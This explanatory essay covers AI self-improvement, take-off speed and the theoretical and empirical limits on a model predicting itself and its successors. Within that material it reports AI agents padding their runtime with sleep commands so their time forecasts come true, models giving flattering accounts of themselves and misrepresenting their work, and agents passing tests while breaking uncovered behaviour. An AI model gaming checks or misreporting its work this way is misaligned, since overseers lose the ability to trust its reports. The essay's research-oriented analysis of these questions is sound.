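# Forecasting limits of recursive self-improvement and the speed of AI take-off

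## Self-improving AI, take-off and the two kinds of forecaster

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. A take-off is the transition from AI that is about as good at research as people are to AI that is far better, and take-off speed is how quickly that transition happens. An intelligence explosion is a take-off in which AI-driven progress keeps accelerating, so that years of progress happen in months or less. RSI can run for years without leading to a take-off, and a take-off can be too slow to be an intelligence explosion.

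Governments and companies want forecasts of take-off because many possible preparations take years. An unusual difficulty in making these forecasts is that AI systems are changing the process while people try to predict it, and the same systems increasingly do some of the predicting.

### How the loop works

At an AI company, the self-improvement loop begins with ordinary research. An engineer asks a model to make a training program run faster. The model writes the code, runs an experiment to test the change, reads the results and proposes what to try next. The company keeps the changes that help and builds them into its next model. That model does the same work better or more cheaply, so the company gives it a larger share, and the loop repeats.

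Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two such developers, though Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

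*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways the workforce can grow. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power ("compute") on those tasks. A gain in efficiency acts much like an increase in the number of automated researchers.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several routes to AI self-improvement: better chip designs, new tools for making chips, cheaper or more effective training of the next model, adjustments that a model makes to its own weights (the numbers that training sets), and changes to the software around the model that lets it use tools. These routes differ greatly in how long one round of improvement takes. A company can deploy better software almost at once, but factories have to make a better chip before anyone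 can use it, so most current work on take-off concentrates on software.

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) very broadly, for anything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, whether progress accelerates explosively or fizzles out. By this definition, RSI has already begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement. More AI participation does not by itself show that this is happening. Under either definition, the loop can run through a whole organisation of people, models, automated tests and data centres, and doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself.

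### The argument about speed since 1965

The idea of self-improving AI goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument does not establish how fast it would happen. It also leaves open whether each improvement is harder to find than the one before, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

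In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated recursive self-improvement in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) Hanson observed that tools have always helped to improve other tools. Occasionally, he argued, a set of tools improves itself unusually fast, but such bursts usually run out, and by his count no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later without becoming radically more productive. Hanson attributed this to good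 tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users rather than one team.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He cared about how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further, and Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains that were doing the designing. An AI that improved its own thinking would improve the mind doing the designing. He expected such a loop either to fizzle out quickly or to lead to runaway improvement, since only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two.

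Neither man's account closely matches the present situation. Yudkowsky pictured a program that reads and rewrites its own source code. Today's models rely on billions of trained numbers that nobody can edit like a program, so a large improvement usually needs a new training run, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. That favours Hanson's expectation of a slower process. But developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly with further training, and nobody knows how much improvement this can produce. Hanson's large community of contributors may also matter less if one company can run millions of automated researchers.

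Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the dispute a common vocabulary. Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which an AI's intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. People supply the effort at first. Once the AI supplies most of it, effort rises with the AI's own intelligence, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. If effort grows in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, each doubling of intelligence takes the same time. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows at a steady pace and each doubling takes longer than the last. Doublings speed up only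 if the ratio of effort to recalcitrance grows by a larger factor than intelligence does.

The ratio helps organise the argument but doesn't settle it, because neither quantity has a unit of measurement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad raises similar doubts about the arguments of Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, and argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

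Bostrom also sorted take-offs by duration. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group, he defined a slow take-off as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many people now use "slow" for something Bostrom would have called moderate, largely because of a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off in this sense would involve growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, before growth sped up further.

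Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate in a 2018 post, although Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast take-off a probability of about a third. Statisticians could check whether his definition had been met, but economic output may lag behind the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but hardly affects the economy until it is close to transforming it, so the four-year doubling never happens. In Yudkowsky's own scenario, output grows at ordinary rates until a sudden catastrophe, so economic figures would give no warning. A claim about take-off speed therefore means little unless its author specifies what counts as the start and end of take-off and how its speed is measured.

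### When, whether and how far

People who argue about take-off often treat three questions as one: when AI systems will be able to do AI research, whether progress will then accelerate, and how far and how fast any acceleration will go.

The evidence is best on timing. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself, but other developers report changes in the same direction.

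Such numbers do not directly measure how much AI accelerates research. If coding fills half the time of a research project, making it instantaneous would at most double the project's pace, whatever share of the code AI had written. The other half might be spent waiting for experiments or deciding what to test. New ideas may also become harder to find. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but describes the resulting acceleration as less well understood. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely a dramatic speed-up was. Some people in the wider debate regard AI for research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

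An acceleration need not become an explosion, since a laboratory could become three times as fast and then stay at that pace. For a software-driven explosion, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* requires a feedback loop strong enough to keep speeding up progress with no growth in compute or human staff. Both are growing at present, which makes the loop's own contribution hard to see. Rapid change in the wider world would not prove that a software-driven explosion was happening either. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers, even without a software feedback loop.

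### What forecasters measure

There is no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research, and Ord points out that there is no agreed conception of intelligence either. Forecasters make do with a few substitute measures.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, though it may need only minutes to do them. The best-known series of measurements comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

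The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. This lets Epoch compare old and new models even where the early tests are now too easy to tell current models apart. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, so forecasters look at points gained per year rather than ratios between scores. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

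Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. It matters because experiments use scarce compute, so even a laboratory with unlimited free code would have to choose which ones to run. Many forecasts of take-off also use a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it had to use one without the other.

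### The improving system and the outside forecaster

Two kinds of forecaster make predictions about the loop. One is the improving system itself. Suppose a model has ten candidate changes to its successor's training and enough compute to test two. It has to predict which will work. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already do this more accurately than human experts. To plan further ahead, the model would also have to predict what its successor will be able to do and which changes the successor will test. The model's forecasts affect the loop because they help determine which successor is built. When a system forecasts its own later outputs, abilities or actions, this is called self-prediction.

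The outside forecaster is a person, institute or model that predicts the self-improvement loop without being the system that is improving. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Whoever makes such an extrapolation needs to know whether a trend will hold while its causes change, and whether companies and governments will let it continue, but doesn't need to know which training change will work. Companies keep much of the relevant data private. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds that the field has few forecasts whose target dates have passed, so forecasters have little to calibrate against.

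People often confuse the outside forecaster with the improving system that forecasts itself, because the outsider can ask the system what it expects. The system's answer is testimony rather than a measurement, and current systems sometimes misrepresent their own work. A proof that a system cannot predict itself does not directly show what an institute can predict from a chart, and the system does not gain knowledge of itself when the institute has a good chart.

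Five things could limit what either party can foresee:

- Self-reference: a system that predicts its own behaviour has to allow for the effect of the prediction on that behaviour.
- A more capable successor: anyone who could say exactly what a cleverer agent would do would already have to be as clever in that respect.
- Reaction to the forecast: people who believe a prediction may act on it and so change the outcome.
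- Chaos in the environment: where small errors in the starting data grow quickly, even a perfect model of the world gives useful forecasts only for a limited time.
- Sensitivity to a poorly measured feedback: a modest difference in the strength of the loop may separate a fizzle from an explosion, and nobody yet knows that strength precisely.

Self-reference is mainly a problem for the system that is improving itself. It affects an outside forecaster only when the forecast influences the self-improvement loop, which happens mainly through other people's reactions. The other limits apply to both, but uncertainty about the loop's feedback is a bigger problem for outsiders, who have to estimate it without the companies' internal records.

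## Why a system cannot fully predict itself

A system that forecasts its own behaviour is part of what it forecasts. Logicians have known since the 1930s that this creates limits that no amount of computing power can remove. These limits are narrower than they first appear, because each rests on premises that real AI systems only partly meet.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose a predictor announces whether a machine will press a button, and the machine is programmed to read the announcement and do the opposite. Whatever the predictor announces will be false, however much it knows about the machine. The best-known result of this kind, which grew out of Alan Turing's work in 1936, is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Mathematicians call such arguments diagonal because Georg Cantor's original,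 from 1891, changes each entry along the diagonal of a table.

The argument needs three premises:

- Access: the machine obtains the prediction before it acts.
- Freedom: the machine can act against the prediction.
- Certainty: the predictor has to commit to one answer that is sure to be right.

A language model that writes down a forecast of its next action meets the access premise, because the forecast becomes part of the text from which the model computes the action. An outside forecaster can keep its forecast secret, but that only helps if the machine can't work out the forecast itself. A machine with a copy of the forecaster's program and enough time can run the program and do the opposite of what it predicts.

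How freely a model can falsify a forecast about itself depends on what the forecast is about. A model that has forecast that it will answer "yes" can easily answer "no", but it can't choose to prove a theorem that is beyond its ability. It can falsify a forecast of success by giving up, but it can falsify a forecast of failure only if it can succeed. The argument therefore applies less to forecasts of ability than to forecasts of choices.

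Few real forecasts meet the certainty premise, because forecasters give probabilities or ranges and accept some errors. Giving probabilities doesn't always avoid the problem. If a machine presses the button exactly when the announced chance of pressing is below one half, no announced chance is accurate. But if the machine's chance of pressing varies smoothly with the announced chance, at least one announcement is accurate. This is called a fixed-point forecast, and it remains correct after everyone has reacted to it. So the diagonal argument rules out a predictor that is always right about every possible machine, but it doesn't show that a predictor must often be wrong about the machines people actually build, few of which are designed to contradict it.

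### No general shortcut

The argument has more practical force when time is limited. If a predictor could work out in a thousand steps what any program will do in its first million, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, with most of the million steps to spare. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no such predictor exists. There is no general shortcut to running the computation. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a precise version of this, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. Keeping the forecast secret would not help, because the program computes the forecast itself.

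In the worst case, a system would need about an hour on the same hardware to predict everything it will do in the next hour, so the prediction would come too late. For a single question, a company can avoid this problem by running a copy of the model on the same prompt beforehand. But a copy is little help when the model's later inputs depend on events that have not happened yet, such as the result of an experiment.

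Many particular computations do have shortcuts. A short formula gives the sum of the numbers from one to a million without a million additions. We can also predict that a chess program will beat a beginner without calculating its moves, which is a simple case of Vingean uncertainty. The theorem doesn't settle whether a self-improvement loop has useful shortcuts, which is an empirical question.

### Popper on future knowledge

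The philosopher Karl Popper brought self-prediction into physics in a two-part 1950 paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*. He disputed Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that a mind with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the entire future. Popper argued that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states, even in a fully deterministic world. It would need a complete and current description of itself, but recording that description changes the machine, so the description is always out of date. Popper compared this to Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it.

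In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. His argument was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and no society can predict by scientific methods what it will only later come to know. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it. AI progress also depends on discoveries, so if the argument works, it applies to take-off as well.

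The rate of discovery may still be predictable when its content is not. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 METR finding that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled every seven months for six years. Nobody in 2019 could have listed the techniques that would sustain this trend, but someone who extrapolated it would have predicted progress fairly well. Popper allowed for this, since he accepted that his argument did not refute every kind of social prediction.

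Popper's premise is convincing for the content of discoveries but much weaker for their rate. The rate tends to be stable when progress comes from many small findings, because the surprises average out. It is less stable when one discovery changes how research itself works, which is the kind of discovery a self-improvement loop is meant to produce. A forecaster who extends a trend into the loop has to assume that no discovery will change the trend. Popper's argument explains why nobody can check this assumption by listing future discoveries, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

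### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, which appeared in a journal in 2008, extended the limit from calculating machines to any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that its physical laws allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup X describes how someone has configured the device, including the question it has to answer.
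- The conclusion Y is the device's answer, which is yes in some histories and no in others.

The device infers a quantity Γ if it can reliably answer every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?". This means that for each possible value γ, there is some setup x such that the conclusion Y answers the question correctly in every history where X = x.

Wolpert proved that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity it cannot infer. One example is whether the device's own conclusion will be no. If the device concludes yes, it is wrong because its conclusion was not no. If it concludes no, it is wrong because the right answer was yes. Wolpert's later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), describes such proofs as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who called all Cretans liars.

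The unanswerable question can look like an ordinary one about the outside world. In Wolpert's example, a computer in a deterministic universe displays a prediction at noon about the state of the universe at one o'clock. H is the set of one o'clock states that the laws of physics produce from all the noon states in which the display reads "yes". If the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock, either answer is wrong, because displaying "yes" puts the universe inside H and displaying "no" puts it outside.

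No program can guarantee that a computer will display the correct answer, even if the program already contains it. This result does not depend on chaos or quantum randomness, and it holds even for computers more powerful than any Turing machine. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that a deterministic universe could be fully predicted.

Wolpert also explains why the limit often doesn't matter. People usually want answers to particular questions, and every quantity can be inferred by some device. A question the improving system cannot answer may therefore be easy for an outside forecaster. Most useful questions also aren't defined in terms of the device's own answer. For example, whether a successor will make fewer coding errors does not seem to be a question about what the system will reply. Wolpert rejects the stronger claim that a forecaster cannot account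 for a prediction's effect on the person who learns it. Engineers who design adaptive control systems routinely handle such effects.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Self-improvement adds a complication, because the system that acts tomorrow may not be the one that makes the forecast today. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that each generation may replace most of the source code, which makes it unclear what "self" refers to. In practice the system has to decide whether to hand over to a successor whose individual actions it can't foresee. One ambitious standard is proof: the system would build the successor only after proving that whatever the successor does will be safe. (The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change helps, sets a similar standard.)

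Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this standard very hard to meet. Let T be a formal proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". One would expect T to be able to prove □P → P, which means that if T proves P, then P is true. The theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" (□P → P) only when it can already prove P. To see why, suppose T proves □P → P, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

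Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares developed it further in papers from 2014 and 2015. Suppose an agent and its planned successor both use T, and the successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that any action the successor takes will be safe. If the agent has not examined an action, it knows only that T will have proved the action safe, and it has to infer from this that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T allows that inference only for actions it can already prove safe one by one. The agent would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

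The agent can avoid this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system that T can prove reliable. But that successor must then give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation loses mathematical strength even though the agents are supposed to be improving. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and later researchers found constructions that avoid parts of the problem, but none fully restores the agent's trust in a successor with an equally strong proof system.

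Löb's theorem applies to trust based on proof, and nobody currently builds AI that way. Companies test a new model and compare it with the old one. Tests give weaker assurance than a proof, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem does rule out a chain of self-improving systems in which each certifies the next, with complete certainty, using the same methods the next will use.

### Reflective oracles and logical induction

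Two lines of work show what becomes possible when certainty is not required. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with a probability above p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

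That small allowance for randomness removes the contradiction created by the contrary machine. The machine queries the oracle about whether it will press the button with a probability above one half, then does the opposite. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the machine presses the button half the time. The true probability is therefore exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random, though its answer there is no more informative than a coin toss. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle exists which is consistent for all such programs at once. Agents that consult it can reason about a world that contains themselves and other agents of equal power. However, no computer can implement the oracle exactly. Later work showed that a program can approach such an oracle in the limit, but there is no general way to tell how close it has come.

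*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. An ordinary computer could in principle run it. The statements include ones about what programs will output and about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm works like a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the prices serve as probabilities. Its central guarantee is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

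It follows that the prices eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient strategy could exploit, often long before a proof is available. The algorithm also forms accurate beliefs about its own current prices and, in a probabilistic sense, trusts its later ones. For a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", it settles on a price so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can reliably profit from knowing which side it is on. This is a probabilistic answer to the diagonal argument, and it weakens Löb's obstacle for beliefs. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern beliefs rather than actions, so they don't establish that a successor is safe.

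### Code that a system has yet to learn

Logical induction deals with facts that follow from what a system already has, but a learning system's behavior also depends on inputs it has not yet received. Some writers on AI safety argue that such a system can't predict its own future behavior well enough to keep it safe. Its present code would have to predict what it will learn from those inputs, although learning from inputs it already knew would have little point. It would then have to predict how the changed code will respond to further unknown inputs, and how those responses will affect the world. Some of these effects return as new inputs and change the code again, so errors can build up at every step.

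This is a strong argument against forecasting the learned code in detail, but a safety case may need much less detail. A program on a computer with no network connection cannot send data over the internet, whatever code it learns. Engineers can prove that an adaptive controller will keep a machine within set limits, given assumptions about the disturbances, without knowing what values the controller will learn. An error rate measured on a large sample is also a good guide to the error rate on new cases from the same source.

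Such bounds and statistics can fail in two ways that matter for self-improvement. First, a system whose outputs change the world also changes the source of its later inputs, so the old sample may stop being representative. Second, a low average error rate gives little assurance about a rare but very harmful action. Bounds and statistics still work for typical behaviour in familiar conditions and for limits enforced from outside, but they do not guarantee that a system will behave well in conditions it has created.

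### How well language models predict their own answers

Researchers have directly measured how accurately real models predict themselves, which the theorems do not determine. They found errors far larger than the theorems require.

Earlier studies suggested that models can predict themselves to some extent. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models were somewhat good at predicting their own outputs. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that each did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues gave models four kinds of test without special training. In one, a model had to name a given word, somewhere between the first and the tenth, of a response it had not yet written, without reasoning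 in text first. The ten models with listed scores were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Across the tests, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Without reasoning in text, GPT-5.2 could also predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning, and its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were.

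Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models were much worse at predicting their general tendencies. They measured how often twelve model configurations from six developers showed particular behaviours across nine evaluations, then asked each configuration to predict its own rates. One evaluation measured, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

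| What the prediction used | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its own measured record on other cases | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast for "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

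If models had special knowledge of themselves, they should predict more accurately when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general, but they did not. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts made from a description were about 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for a generic agent. Frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller ones, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

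The two sets of results can both be right because they concern different kinds of self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next response, and its accuracy on new types of question rose from 46% to 74%. Its ability to describe its general tendencies barely changed, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. They hypothesize that the calculation producing a response already contains information about that response, while a tendency across many situations does not appear in any single calculation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also calls the evidence on models' privileged access to their own states mixed. General tendencies matter more for self-improvement because a developer wants to know how a model will act over thousands of unfamiliar tasks.

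Blandfort and Pawar gave four models records of their own behaviour and trained them to predict a general tendency, how readily they agree with statements. All four got better at this, but the training also changed how readily they agreed. On a measure based on agreement rates, the average shift was 0.27 for Llama and about 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. The same weights produce both a model's behaviour and its predictions about that behaviour, so what it learns may partly describe the model as it was before the training.

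### Success and running time

A system that plans its own improvement also needs to know which tasks it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by asking models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In a second experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, and each contract had an even chance of being within the model's ability. A model gained one dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. The models saw the result of each contract they took, yet all of them continued to predict success more than half the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly because they turned more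 work down.

Models' estimates were no more realistic on longer tasks. Kaddour and colleagues gave coding agents 100 substantial software repairs, then asked a separate agent built on the same model how likely each repair was to be correct. They also asked for estimates before work began. The last two columns below give the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

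| Model | Predicted success after the work | Actual success | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made with less information separated successes from failures slightly better, but with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible-looking repair raises the reviewer's estimate. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered all estimates by about the same amount, so they were no better at separating successes from failures.

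Newer results are similar. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model tested on two sets of command-line tasks overestimated its success, by 13 to 41 percentage points. GLM-5.2 was the best calibrated, and small models were generally worse. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined two small agents on simulated household tasks. Their confidence distinguished hard tasks from easy ones fairly well, but difficulty is a fact about the task that an outside observer can also know. When the same agent attempted the same task several times, a rule based only on the number of steps taken identified the failures better than the agent's stated confidence did.

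Models' forecasts of their own running time err in the other direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research, and timed them in separate runs with no deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 3.8, its GPT-6 Astra by 2.9 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 2.6. Most forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

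When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead told Astra how long to work, its running time was typically off by a factor of only 1.18. An agent can make a statement about its own running time come true by choosing when to stop, even if it couldn't have predicted how long the task needed. In 14 of the 158 runs whose records they could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran an explicit sleep command. Asking Astra to work about sixteen times as long raised its score on only 23% of tasks.

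## Predicting a more capable successor

A self-improving system has to predict its successor, which is harder than predicting itself because the successor should reason better than it does. People face the same problem once an AI is more capable than they are. Neither the system nor people can list what the more capable AI will do, but both can sometimes predict what it will achieve.

### Vingean uncertainty

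The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He recalled that when he once tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying nobody could write such a story.

Vingean uncertainty means that as a system becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of their result. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety concepts, explains the term with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted its moves unaided. But they knew that it searched for winning moves, so they could expect it to win.

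Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue and give a probability to each of its legal moves on every turn. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, you expect the same moves from both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecast of the result therefore depends on knowing how the player chooses its moves, which your move-by-move probabilities leave out.

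The principle has exceptions. In noughts and crosses, people already know perfect play, so a more intelligent player can't surprise them. A person with enough paper could also predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its whole calculation by hand, as a reader commented on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, but this would take far longer than the game itself.

Predicting what a more capable system will achieve requires a known goal and good evidence that the system is competent at reaching it. If a company asks a capable agent to make a training program run faster, the company can reasonably predict that the program will run faster, but not how the agent will do this or what else will change. Chess is a poor guide to such side effects because only the result on the board matters. A forecast that a coding agent will pass a set of tests is correct whether the agent repairs the fault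 or satisfies the tests while breaking something they don't cover.

Forecasts are even weaker when the goal is unclear. Arbital notes that an observer may recognise some of a system's methods without knowing its goal. For example, superconducting cables in an alien machine suggest that it moves electricity efficiently, but the observer still wouldn't know what result to expect. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, whereas a language model's goals develop during training, and nobody can identify them simply by inspecting the model.

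Designs for self-improving systems differ mainly in the evidence they require before they accept a successor whose exact actions nobody can foresee.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The most demanding design is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes as a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the cost of computation and whatever is known about the environment. They also state the utility the machine should maximise, which is typically the expected sum of all rewards r from the present time t to the end of its life T:

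u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The search part generates candidate rewrites and attempts proofs about them. The machine makes a rewrite when the search part proves that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The rewrite may also replace the search part. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching longer for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

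The proof concerns expected reward, so in principle the machine doesn't have to predict each action of its rewritten self, although Löb's theorem makes such proofs hard to obtain. The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove is beneficial. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof, even with unlimited computing power, and a real machine would also run out of time before proving many statements that do have one.

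In practice, the lack of usable axioms is a bigger obstacle. Whether a language model benefits from a new testing tool depends on the task and how the model was trained, and nobody can write that down as axioms. Schmidhuber argues that when a rewrite can't be proved useful, humans can't do much either. But engineers routinely make changes they can't prove useful, by trying them out.

### Testing changes instead

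Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change, but the agent can rewrite the program. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
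2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to Python software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the SWE-bench tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and now made several attempts and chose the best. These changes also improved results with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the SWE-bench score rose from 19% to 59.5%.

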